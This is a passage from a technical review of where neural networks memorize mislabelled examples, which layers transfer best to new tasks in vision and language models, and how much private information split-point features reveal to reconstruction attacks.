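For mislabelled examples, accuracy here means the share of wrong labels the network reproduces. It falls below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the network now gives most of these pictures their true class. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary dropout and a network with most of its connections removed still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong labels.

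The clean examples that the network lost were mostly ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. How many it loses depends on the share of neurons that are permanent. On CIFAR-10, raising that share from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean training examples from 84.2% to 93.0% and the share of wrong labels retained from 2.9% to 4.9%.

This experiment comes closest to feature separation of all those on wrong labels. It doesn't involve choosing a depth, because it divides the feature of every layer into a part to keep and a part to remove. It has to start before training, so it can't clean up an already trained network. It also protects privacy less than the table might suggest. If a person's identity appears in many training photographs, it is a shared pattern, which the permanent neurons could learn.

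### Why reading and changing can disagree

The layer where a probe can first read a wrong label can be far from the parts of the network that the label depends on, which are found by changing weights or activations. For example, a neuron in the second layer might respond to a scratch on one mislabelled photograph, and the last layer might have a large weight connecting that neuron to the answer "smiling". The neuron's activation is only one number among hundreds, so in the second layer the photograph is still close to other frowning faces, and a nearest-neighbour probe gives the true label. The wrong label first appears at the output, even though switching off the neuron in the second layer would remove it.

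In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found something similar in small language models. They trained an eight-layer model on invented facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" For 5% of the training questions, they replaced the answer with a random name. A model could memorize such an answer without working out who Adam's mentor is.

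Linear probes could read the wrong answers only from about layer 4 onward. Du and colleagues then removed the directions that identified the mentor from the feature, one layer at a time, and measured how likely the model was to give the memorized answer. That likelihood fell most when they removed the directions at layer 2, before the wrong answer was readable. At that layer, the model was still computing that Drew was the mentor and using this to retrieve the false answer. Because Du and colleagues altered activations and left the weights unchanged, their experiment shows that recalling the memorized answer depends on the mentor's identity, but it doesn't show where training stored that answer.

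In another experiment, a four-layer model was trained to add four-digit numbers, with false sums as the labels for some examples. Early in training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the examples with false labels, though it had never seen those correct sums. It began to memorize the false sums only later. Even after it had memorized them, the first digit of the correct sum could be read one layer before the output about half the time, and the first digit of the false sum about 10% of the time. At the output, the false digit could almost always be read and the correct one almost never.

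The relevant evidence depends on what an engineer wants to do. An engineer who cuts a network at some layer and trains a new classifier on the features needs to know whether the wrong label can be read from that layer, which is what probes test. Probe results support cutting before the last few layers, which may also have lost features that other tasks need. The experiments on weights are more relevant to erasing a memorized example from a network that stays whole, and their results are a reason not to edit only the last layers. Neither kind of evidence favors the middle layers in particular.

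### Wrong labels in language models

Dankers and Titov applied these methods to language models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including BERT and a small Pythia model, on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the training labels changed. The tasks ranged from sorting news by topic to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Unusually, they first checked whether the methods could find memorization. They trained a whole model on one task but let a second task, with wrong labels, change only two adjacent layers, at the bottom, middle or top. A good method should identify one of those two layers. Retraining layers on clean examples did so almost perfectly, as did swapping in layers from a model trained on the correct labels. Gradients and probes were right just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The test favors the more successful methods, because the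 memorization was introduced layer by layer and those methods also work layer by layer. Still, it is a reason to give less weight to Maini and colleagues' gradient results than to their retraining results.

In the ordinary fine-tuned models, changing any one layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorized labels. For two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, removing them all required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. To see why, Dankers and Titov drew a line between the centres of two classes at each layer and tracked the mislabelled examples along it. These examples moved gradually from their true class towards the wrong one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this movement in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few.

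They calculate a "centre of gravity" for memorization by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's importance. The results lie close to the middle layer, somewhat towards the early side. These values mostly reflect how widely the memorization is spread, but they are easy to misread as showing that it is concentrated in the middle. A 12-layer model would score 6.5 if all its layers memorized equally, or if only layers 1 and 12 did.

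When a model generalized better on a task, its mislabelled examples crossed over to the wrong class in later layers. The rank correlation was 0.75 across all the models and between 0.72 and 0.94 within each one. This could help explain why image researchers so often found memorization in late layers, if their networks had learned the underlying task well. It also means that a layer unaffected by wrong labels in one task may be heavily affected in another. Training conditions can also change where the crossover happens, since Shi and colleagues found that noise moves the separation of classes towards shallow layers.

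In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to locating memorized labels in the middle, and it counts against separating features there if the goal is to use layers free of memorized labels. In a later doctoral thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, Dankers (2025) concludes more broadly that models memorize over a range of layers and that memorization is intertwined with their ability to generalize.

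### Random labels the network never learned

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) train a network on correct labels. Alongside it, they train a single linear layer, the "head", to predict a random label for each training picture from the network's features. The head's training doesn't alter the network, so its success shows how easily a linear layer can tell individual pictures apart.

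Researchers attached a head to each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer trained on the roughly 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet with 100,000 different random labels. The head after the first block predicted almost none of the labels. Accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% after the last block. Heads on an untrained network failed, so training had made the pictures easier to tell apart.

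This is weaker evidence than it seems that late layers memorize, because the first block holds at least as much information about each picture, but in a form that a linear layer can't use. A high score also doesn't mean that the network needed to memorize the picture. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.08 between the pictures' scores and Feldman's measure.

When RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model related to BERT, was trained to sort questions by topic, accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then fell. Becker and colleagues suggest that the model may be larger than the dataset requires. This was one model on one dataset, but it shows that accuracy doesn't always rise towards the output. If the noise to avoid is detail about individual examples, layer 7 would be the worst layer in this model to take features from.

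They also trained the vision transformer to make the heads fail. Penalizing only the head on the last block lowered its accuracy but raised accuracy in blocks 2 to 6. Penalizing only the head on block 8 reduced accuracy there almost to zero, but accuracy recovered within a few blocks. The detail must therefore still have been in block 8, in a form a linear head could not read, as in the XOR example.

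Removing this detail didn't always help. Penalizing the last block raised the transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer pictures per class, similar penalties lowered test accuracy in two different architectures. This may be because a network with only a few examples of a class can do no better than memorize them individually.

### Repeated text and stored facts

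Much of the recent research on memorization in language models is about text that a model can repeat word for word. This text is usually ordinary language, and the model's general knowledge of language helps to produce it, whereas a wrong label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied such text in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from throughout training. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), continued with exactly the next 32. For saved copies of each model, they simulated a training step and split its effect on a passage's loss into three factors:

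effect = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the weight change) × cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the weight change and the direction that would most improve the model's prediction of the passage. They calculated this for each group of layers. Contributions to memorization came from the whole model, but memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and training on a passage was best aligned with improving it there. Passages that occur many times in the training data were also the ones that other training kept eroding, mainly in the lowest four layers. That may be why the model needed to see them so often.

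To test this causally, researchers set a tiny fraction of the most influential weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, this eliminated nearly all verbatim repetition of memorized text and changed the loss on other text only slightly. Training had changed the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) the most, but removing weights there damaged the whole model along with the memorized text. Most of the effective removals were in attention layers, which move information between tokens. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, one of the parallel units in such a layer, could be enough to stop the repetition.

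This result is hard to extend to other models, and even harder to extend to wrong labels, a question Eichin and colleagues leave open. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared six families of language models, including Pythia. They disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much memorized text the model could still reproduce. The heads important for reproducing this text lay at similar depths within a family but at different depths in different families. The concentration in lower layers could therefore partly reflect how Pythia's developers trained the models.

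Storing a fact is memorization in the everyday sense, but it isn't noise, because a model that has learned the capital of France can use it in sentences it has never seen. Dankers and Titov review studies that place facts in different layers, including the lower layers, the lower-middle ones (around layer 18 of 48 in one model) and the top layers of BERT. One of these studies found that the layers a localization method selects don't predict which layers are best to edit. The same gap between locating information and changing it appears with wrong labels.

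## Which depth transfers best to new tasks

The experiments with wrong labels are a reason to leave out the last few layers when reusing a network on a new task. But if only the very early layers are kept, most of the processing still has to be learned. Stopping at a middle layer might therefore be a sensible compromise. Transfer experiments can test this directly, because they compare the layers of one network on the same new task.

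### Transplanted layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated where an image network's features change from general to specific. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half.

To test layer 3, they copied the first three layers of network A, froze them, and added five new layers with random weights, which they trained on task B. If the resulting network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the features of layer 3 are general, at least for task B. They repeated this for every number of copied layers from one to seven.

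Splitting a network between layers might itself reduce accuracy, so the experiment also included a control. The first layers of network B were copied and frozen, and the layers above them were retrained on task B. Because the task is the same, any loss of accuracy can't come from the frozen features being too specific to another task.

Network B was right 62.5% of the time. The control matched it with one or two frozen layers but did worse with three to six, especially four and five. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training in a way that the new upper layers couldn't relearn alone. With six or seven frozen layers, the control was nearly as accurate as network B because there was little left to relearn.

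Layers 1 and 2 of network A transferred to task B almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Comparison with the control shows that most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5 and from features specific to task A at layers 6 and 7.

Cutting this network in the middle did the most damage, for a reason unrelated to noise. This damage doesn't occur when the original upper layers stay in use, as when a phone runs the early layers and a server runs the rest. It could return if a separation method changes the feature at the split point, because the upper layers would then receive input they hadn't adapted to. This network had no residual connections, and networks that have them may behave differently.

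How general a layer appears also depends on how similar the two tasks are. Random halves of ImageNet are similar because related classes are split between them. Each half contains about half of the 13 kinds of cat, for example. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, accuracy had dropped 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for random halves. Features from the distant task still worked better than random weights.

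The losses, including those from copying late layers, occurred only when the copied layers stayed frozen. When the copied layers continued training on the new task, which is called fine-tuning, the networks beat those trained only on the new task by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied.

This design favors early layers, because new upper layers trained on 645,000 pictures can learn to do the processing that the copied layers don't. Most later studies instead fit a linear probe to each layer, which favors later layers because a probe can do little processing of its own. The first layer's edge detectors transfer perfectly in the transplant test, but a linear probe on them would recognize few objects. The two methods can therefore rank the same layers in opposite orders.

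### The tunnel effect

Linear probes divide some networks fairly sharply into two parts. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several image networks and probed every layer on the training task. Probe accuracy rose close to the network's final accuracy over the early layers, which they call the extractor, and improved little over the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the final accuracy, or 98% by a stricter standard.

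| Network | Training images | Start of tunnel (95%) | Start of tunnel (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 (31% of depth) | layer 5 (38%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 (36%) | layer 7 (36%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 (42%) | layer 8 (42%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 (58%) | layer 29 (85%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 (85%) | layer 30 (88%) |
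| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 (50%) | layer 17 (50%) |

Layers in the tunnel compress the features. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably. They counted the singular values of the features' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Features of images from the same class moved closer together, and the class centres moved apart.

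Next, they trained probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the CIFAR-10 networks had never seen. Accuracy on these classes declined across the tunnel's layers, as did the rank, and in most experiments the last layer before the tunnel was the best. A network that only has to distinguish ten classes needs only about ten directions, so differences that matter for other classes become faint, even if they don't disappear. Cheng and colleagues found that late layers can also drop surplus interactions without harming performance on the original task, but some of those interactions may be useful for a new one.

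The tunnel doesn't begin at a fixed fraction of a network's depth. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the fully connected network deeper, the tunnel grew longer but still began at layer 4. Layer 4 is a third of the way through a 12-layer network but a sixth of the way through a 24-layer one. The task seems to determine how many layers the extractor needs. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 9 after training on three of the ten CINIC-10 classes and at layer 17 after training on all ten.

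### When the tunnel disappears

All these networks learned from 32-by-32-pixel images, most with only ten classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined whether the effect depends on such conditions. They trained 64 networks, varying the architecture, training data and image size, and fitted 8,604 probes. They tested each network on eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft and pets.

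They measure a tunnel by the share of accuracy on new data that survives to the last layer before the output:

*r* = 100 × *a*_p / *a*_m,

where *a*_p is the probe's accuracy at that layer and *a*_m is its accuracy at the best layer. If a probe recognizes 60% of the flowers from the best layer and 45% from the last one, *r* is 75%. Anything below 80% counts as a strong tunnel, and 95% or more counts as none. By this standard 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had none. These counts don't show how common tunnels are in practice, since the researchers deliberately trained many of the networks in unfavorable conditions, such as without data augmentation.

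Accuracy on new data can also begin to fall well before the point where Masarczyk and colleagues would place the tunnel, so choosing a layer by its accuracy on the original task can mean going too deep. In one 17-layer network, the probe for the training task reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9.

Several changes to the networks or their training had large effects:

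| Change | Accuracy retained on new data |
|---|---|
| Adding augmentation (random crops and flips) | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| Keeping full resolution in the first stages of a VGG network | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| Going from 11 to 17 layers in a VGG network | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| Going from a 17-layer VGG with 3 × 3 first filters to a ResNet-18 with 7 × 7 ones | 76.7% → 66.7% |
| Going from an 11-layer VGG to a ResNet-34 with more parameters per training picture | 87.2% → 62.8% |

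The last two comparisons change the whole architecture, so they can't isolate the effect of filter size or the number of parameters. Harun and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. In that model, the number of training classes had the largest effect on the accuracy retained, and augmentation had the second largest. More pictures per class made little difference. Network size played a minor role, although Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to networks being too large for their task.

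Harun and colleagues then tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet collection. Only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. They conclude that more diverse training data makes the extractor longer, until it fills the whole network. When it does, the last layer before the output transfers best.

The two groups also disagree about whether the tunnel's content is specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the first version's tunnel with the later version's left accuracy on the first task almost unchanged (92.0% against 92.5%). When Harun and colleagues made the same swap with a ResNet-18 trained on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. Late layers may do little more than compress when the task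 is easy, but in this harder case they had evidently learned something important.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

A network may also have to recognize the same classes under new conditions. Uselis and Oh (2025) studied several such changes in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training, but this relationship later changes. They trained probes on each layer using labelled examples from the new conditions, then compared the best intermediate layer with the last layer before the output. For ResNets, the intermediate layer was better by 16.8 percentage points on the coloured digits and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For vision transformers, it was better by only 1.1 and 1.3 points, and it was slightly worse on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

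Intermediate layers often did better even when the probes learned only from the original data. On the CelebA faces, using an intermediate layer improved accuracy by 20% for the group with the lowest accuracy. However, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using labelled examples from the new conditions, so the result doesn't show how to choose a layer without such examples.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also found that the best layer depends on conditions. They fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 features from 15 vision models and tested them on corrupted pictures. The more severe the corruption, the earlier the best layer was. One would expect such a result if noise, in the sense of random damage to the picture, accumulates with depth. It could equally mean that late layers are well adapted to clean pictures and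 handle unfamiliar input badly.

Across 18 image datasets, searching for the best place to probe helped more on the difficult ones, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between difficulty and improvement. This is partly because easy datasets leave little room to improve. One model's probe was already 99.7% accurate on flowers, so it could gain at most 0.3 points.

A transformer layer performs several operations in sequence, and most studies probe only the final result. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places within each layer and found that the most useful was usually inside the feedforward part, which processes each patch of the picture separately. Probing there in the last layer captured 41.9% of the gain from an exhaustive search, compared with 31.9% from choosing the best depth but still probing each layer's final result. The feature inside the feedforward part usually contains more numbers,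 which may give the probe an advantage. Even so, advice to use the middle layer needs to specify where in the layer to take the feature from.

### Language models and the middle layers

The best-known evidence for middle layers comes from language models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested features from every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

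An intermediate layer can easily beat the last one by chance. If all 24 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, one of the first 23 would come first on about 96% of tasks. The average gain over the last layer is therefore better evidence for intermediate layers than the number of tasks on which one of them wins.

To explain the gains, Skean and colleagues measured three properties of each layer. One is entropy, which describes how evenly the features spread over the available directions. If *λ*ᵢ is the amount of variation along direction *i*, and *p*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ / Σ*λ*ⱼ is its share of the total, the entropy in its most common form is

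*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

If four directions have equal shares, exp(*S*) is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the features lie almost on a line and exp(*S*) is about 1.2. Skean and colleagues calculated this for the tokens within one text, which they call prompt entropy, and for a collection of texts, each represented by its average token.

Another property is curvature. As the model reads a text, the features of successive tokens trace a path, and curvature is the average angle between one step and the next:

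*C* = average of arccos [*v*ₖ₊₁ · *v*ₖ / (‖*v*ₖ₊₁‖ ‖*v*ₖ‖)], with *v*ₖ = *z*ₖ₊₁ − *z*ₖ,

where *z*ₖ is the feature of token *k*. A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a path that turns a right angle at every token has a curvature of 90 degrees. Skean and colleagues interpret a smooth path as a sign that the layer represents the text as a whole more than its individual words.

To measure invariance, researchers made two altered copies of each text, for example by swapping characters, and tested whether the copies' features were closer to each other than to those of other texts. In a layer with high invariance, typing errors change the features little, but the features still distinguish one text from another.

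In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token compresses the text there, keeping the meaning and discarding low-level noise, and that the last layer becomes too specialized for prediction. BERT, which sees the whole text at once, showed milder changes. Of five vision transformers, the four that don't predict images patch by patch kept improving up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, which does, had both its drop in entropy and its best accuracy at intermediate depth.

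This pattern supports the idea that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or pictures. But Skean and colleagues tested the vision models only on ImageNet, which probably closely resembles the models' training data. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers worked better on hand-drawn sketches in all four families of vision models they compared, three of which don't predict patches in sequence. Earlier layers can apparently work better on an unfamiliar task whatever the training objective.

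The link between the measures and layer quality is also less clear than the explanation suggests. All of them correlated strongly with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but so would anything that changes steadily towards the middle layers and then back, as the scores do. One of the measures, an invariance score called LiDAR, is supposed to be high in good layers but was lowest in this model's middle layers.

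Skean and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by replacing words in the input with random tokens. Entropy rose most in the first few layers, and deeper layers were less sensitive, so random input noise did not build up with depth in this model.

### Broad features or compressed ones

Other researchers use intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the features near a given point. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it occupies three dimensions. One method estimates intrinsic dimension from each point's distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For points scattered evenly in *d* dimensions, the average of ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) is 1/*d*, so an average of 0.1 indicates about ten dimensions.

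*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues in which intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers of image networks and then fell sharply. Networks with a lower dimension in the layers near the end generalized better. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a related measure for four models trained on tabular data. The size and timing of the peak differed considerably between the models.

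A low dimension near the end of a network therefore seems to help on the task it was trained for, while the tunnel experiments link a low rank to poor performance on new classes. Both can be true because compression removes differences that the original task doesn't need but another task might, so compression can't serve as a general measure of a layer's quality.

The middle layers of a language model can also look compressed by one measure and expanded by another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scan studies and finds support for the idea that intermediate layers match brain activity better than other layers do. In one of these studies, intermediate layers built up higher-dimensional features as training progressed, whereas Skean and colleagues describe the middle layers as a bottleneck. Both findings can be true if the tokens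 within each text become more alike while different texts spread out in more directions. Compression would then be only part of the reason middle layers work well.

### Against a fixed depth

A larger survey of language models, *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the best layer varies. It probed 25 mostly small models, with 66 to 581 million parameters, on 13 datasets and recorded the best layer in 617 runs. Each run combined a model, a dataset, a type of probe and a way of reading the feature.

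| Task | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Classifying pairs of sentences | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Rating the similarity of sentences | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| All runs | 29.7% | 22.7% | 47.6% |

If the best layer were random, it would fall in the middle third about a third of the time. It fell there less often than that overall, and less than a tenth of the time in classification. The multiple-choice results look almost exactly like chance. In the models that predict the next token, some layer in the first third always came within about one percentage point of the best score on these questions, so the location of the best layer made little difference to the score.

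The median best layer can hide this variation. For encoder-decoder models, which read a whole text before producing another, the median was 17% of the way through the network, but in a quarter of the runs the best layer was beyond 83%. Batra and colleagues tested next-token models only on multiple-choice questions. The median there was 54%, but the best layers were spread evenly over the whole depth, so it doesn't show that middle layers transfer best.

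The best depth depended heavily on how the probe read the features. When it averaged the features of all the tokens in a text, a method called mean pooling, 61.1% of runs peaked in the first third of the layers. When it read only CLS, the special summary token that models such as BERT place at the start of every text, 66.8% of runs peaked in the last third. CLS is the same for every text before the first layer, so later layers have to gather information into it. An average of all the tokens already contains information about the words at that point, which may be enough to recognize a topic or a mood.

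The difference also appears within classification, the only task for which Batra and colleagues used mean pooling, so the task alone doesn't explain it. Of the 144 classification runs with mean pooling, 88 (61%) peaked early, compared with 33 of the 143 (23%) that read a single token. The best depth in the same model can therefore change simply because an engineer averages the tokens instead of reading one.

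### Choosing a layer without labels

Finding the best layer usually requires labelled examples of the new task and a probe for every layer. In 383 evaluations of BERT-like models, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic, since the highest of many scores tends to benefit from luck. Batra and colleagues tried to capture part of the gain without labels, using a score called the Stable Geometry Index:

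*G* = *R* + *C* + *S* + *P*.

They calculate the first three terms from the features of unlabelled texts, after scaling each measurement across the layers of the model:

- *C*, for capacity, rewards features that spread over many directions. It uses nearly the same calculation as exp(*S*) above.
- *S*, for stability, rewards layers whose weakest directions aren't too faint compared with their strongest, and whose intrinsic dimension is high.
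- *R*, for residual, concerns the strengths of the directions, sorted from largest to smallest. In many trained networks these follow a power law, which is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *R* rewards layers that depart from that line.

The last term, *P*, depends only on the layer's fractional depth, *d*, and not on the features. It is proportional to *d*⁴(1 − *d*), which Batra and colleagues chose because earlier probing studies had often found the best layers in the late middle. The term peaks at *d* = 0.8. Scaled to a maximum of 1, it is about 0.38 halfway through the network, 0.02 at a fifth of the depth and 0 at the last layer.

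Choosing a layer by the index gained 1.20 points over using the last layer, or 40% of the possible gain. The chosen layer was among the three best in 51.7% of evaluations, compared with 38.9% for the last layer. Choosing by the number of effective directions alone gained only 0.45 points, and choosing by entropy or intrinsic dimension alone was worse than using the last layer. These results are a further reason to doubt that any one of these measures explains why a layer transfers well.

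Although *P* can contribute only about 1 point to a maximum of 7, the result is sensitive to it. Removing it reduced the gain to 0.73 points, and doubling it reduced the gain to 0.38. Batra and colleagues compared these variants on the same 383 evaluations they used for their main result, so the advantage of the chosen version may be smaller on new data. The selector also has a depth preference partly built in, which makes its choices weaker evidence about which depth is best. Its choices of early layers are more informative because they go against that preference. In 84 evaluations it picked a layer in the first fifth of the model, and these layers beat the last layer by 2.30 points on average.

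For next-token models the average gain was only 0.11 points. The index improved on the last layer by 2.8 to 5.1 points on three of four larger models, but by only 0.89 points on the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, which is a next-token model. Odonnat and colleagues do recommend a fixed position for language models, a normalization step inside the layer at 60% of the depth, which captured 86% of the available gain on average. This is a useful default for the models and tasks they tested, but Batra and colleagues' results suggest that other tasks or ways of reading the feature could easily require a different position.

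### More than one layer

The advantage of a middle layer can also depend on how much the classifier on top of it can learn. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, compared several ways of using frozen language models. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. With Qwen3-8B and the simple evaluation that Skean and colleagues used, the last layer scored 48.1% and the best layer 71.0%. A small network trained on the last layer alone scored 81.4%.

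The small network on the last layer beat the best single layer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and classification task. So much of the information that seemed to be missing from the last layer was there, but in a form the simpler method couldn't use, as in the XOR example. The small network had no consistent advantage on sentence-similarity tasks, so this doesn't explain every case where an earlier layer did better.

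Combining all the layers worked even better. A network that exchanged information between the layers scored 92.3% on the bank questions, and its predictions drew on many layers roughly equally. If only accuracy on a new task matters, there may be no need to choose a depth.

These experiments measure how useful a layer's features are for tasks the network wasn't trained on. For a smile detector, recognizing the person is one of those tasks. A layer that keeps many kinds of variation gives an engineer more information to use, but it may also keep the person's identity readable. Late layers that compress strongly may weaken identity information, along with everything else the smile task doesn't need. None of these studies tried to remove information from features, so the best layer for a new task may not be the one where unwanted information is easiest to remove.

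## How much sensitive content each layer reveals

If a person can still be identified from the layers that transfer best, an engineer needs to know how much each layer reveals. Researchers measure this in two ways. One is to try to reconstruct the original photograph *x* from the layer's feature and compare the reconstruction *x̂* with *x*, often by the mean squared error ‖*x̂* − *x*‖²/*d*, where *d* is the number of pixel values. The other is to predict a sensitive attribute from the feature and count how often the prediction is right.

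A layer can reveal an attribute even when nobody can reconstruct the photograph from its output. For example, if the output is a single number, 1 if the person is a woman and 0 otherwise, it reveals gender completely. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about whether attributes leak. A successful one usually means that they do, since anyone with an accurate copy of the photograph can run an ordinary face recognizer on it.

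Average pixel error is also a crude measure. If 1% of the pixels are wrong by half the brightness range and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. That error is low enough to count as a good copy, but the copy may be useless for recognizing the person if the wrong pixels are the eyes.

### Reconstruction at early split points

Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *P3SL*, describe a system that helps small devices choose their own split points. To see what each choice exposes, they tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 pictures from ten split points of VGG16-BN, a VGG-16 with batch normalization, and scored each copy's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. The score fell as the split point moved deeper, and it was about the same whether the network was untrained or partly trained. In an example table, the score was 0.53 at the first split point and 0.37 at the deepest.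 Adding heavy noise to the feature lowered the deepest score only to 0.33, so 0.37 is probably close to the score of an unrecognizable picture.

The ten split points don't reach the middle of the network. Fan and colleagues count normalization and pooling as separate steps, so the tenth split point comes after only four of the 13 convolutional layers.

The attacker also had to estimate the device's weights and the photograph together, which gets harder with depth because every extra layer adds weights to estimate. Some of the fall in similarity therefore comes from the attacker not knowing the weights. A company that built the network and already has its weights wouldn't face this difficulty.

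### Leakage without a particular attack

A network that resists every known attack may fail against a new one. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) point out that this has already happened to several schemes. Some researchers therefore calculate leakage from the network itself.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, start from how strongly a feature reacts to small changes in the pixels. They imagine adding random noise with standard deviation *σ* to the feature and calculate the Fisher information,

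*F* = *J*ᵀ*J* / *σ*²,

where *J* holds the rate of change of every entry of the feature with respect to every pixel value. If an attacker's estimate of the pixels is right on average, its covariance is at least *F*⁻¹. For example, suppose that raising a single pixel by 1 raises the feature by 10, and *σ* is 1. Then *F* is 100, and the estimate of that pixel has a standard deviation of at least 0.1. If the feature rises by only 0.1, *F* is 0.01 and the minimum is 10, which makes the estimate useless for a pixel that ranges from −1 to 1.

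Deng, Lu and Duan turn this into a score called FSInfo, averaged over photographs:

FSInfo = −(1/2*d*) E[*d* log(2π*e*) − log det *F*].

A higher score means more leakage. The two cases above score about 0.88 and −3.72.

Changes in the score had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the error of an actual attack across four split points of VGG-5 and four of ResNet-18. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate strongly over four points, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Widening the layers raised leakage substantially, while adding depth lowered it more moderately. In VGG-9, leakage could even rise from the third split point to the fourth, where the number of channels doubles from 64 to 128.

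FSInfo can rise despite the data processing inequality because Deng, Lu and Duan assume fresh noise of the same size at whichever layer they examine. That noise hides less when a layer represents the same content with more numbers or larger ones. Multiplying every entry of a feature by 10 would raise FSInfo by log 10, or about 2.3, although dividing by 10 would undo the change. Comparisons between layers therefore depend partly on how large the activations are.

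To save computation, they also keep only the diagonal of *F*, which treats each pixel separately. If a feature contains only the sum of two pixels, nobody can recover either pixel from it, and the determinant of *F* is 0. But the diagonal version gives each pixel a positive value, so it counts both as recoverable. This shortcut overstates leakage wherever a layer mixes pixels, presumably most in late layers.

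Leakage also depends on how long the network has trained. FSInfo started high in untrained networks, fell during early training and rose again as training continued, which Deng, Lu and Duan attribute to memorization. A split point that leaked little halfway through training could therefore leak more by the end.

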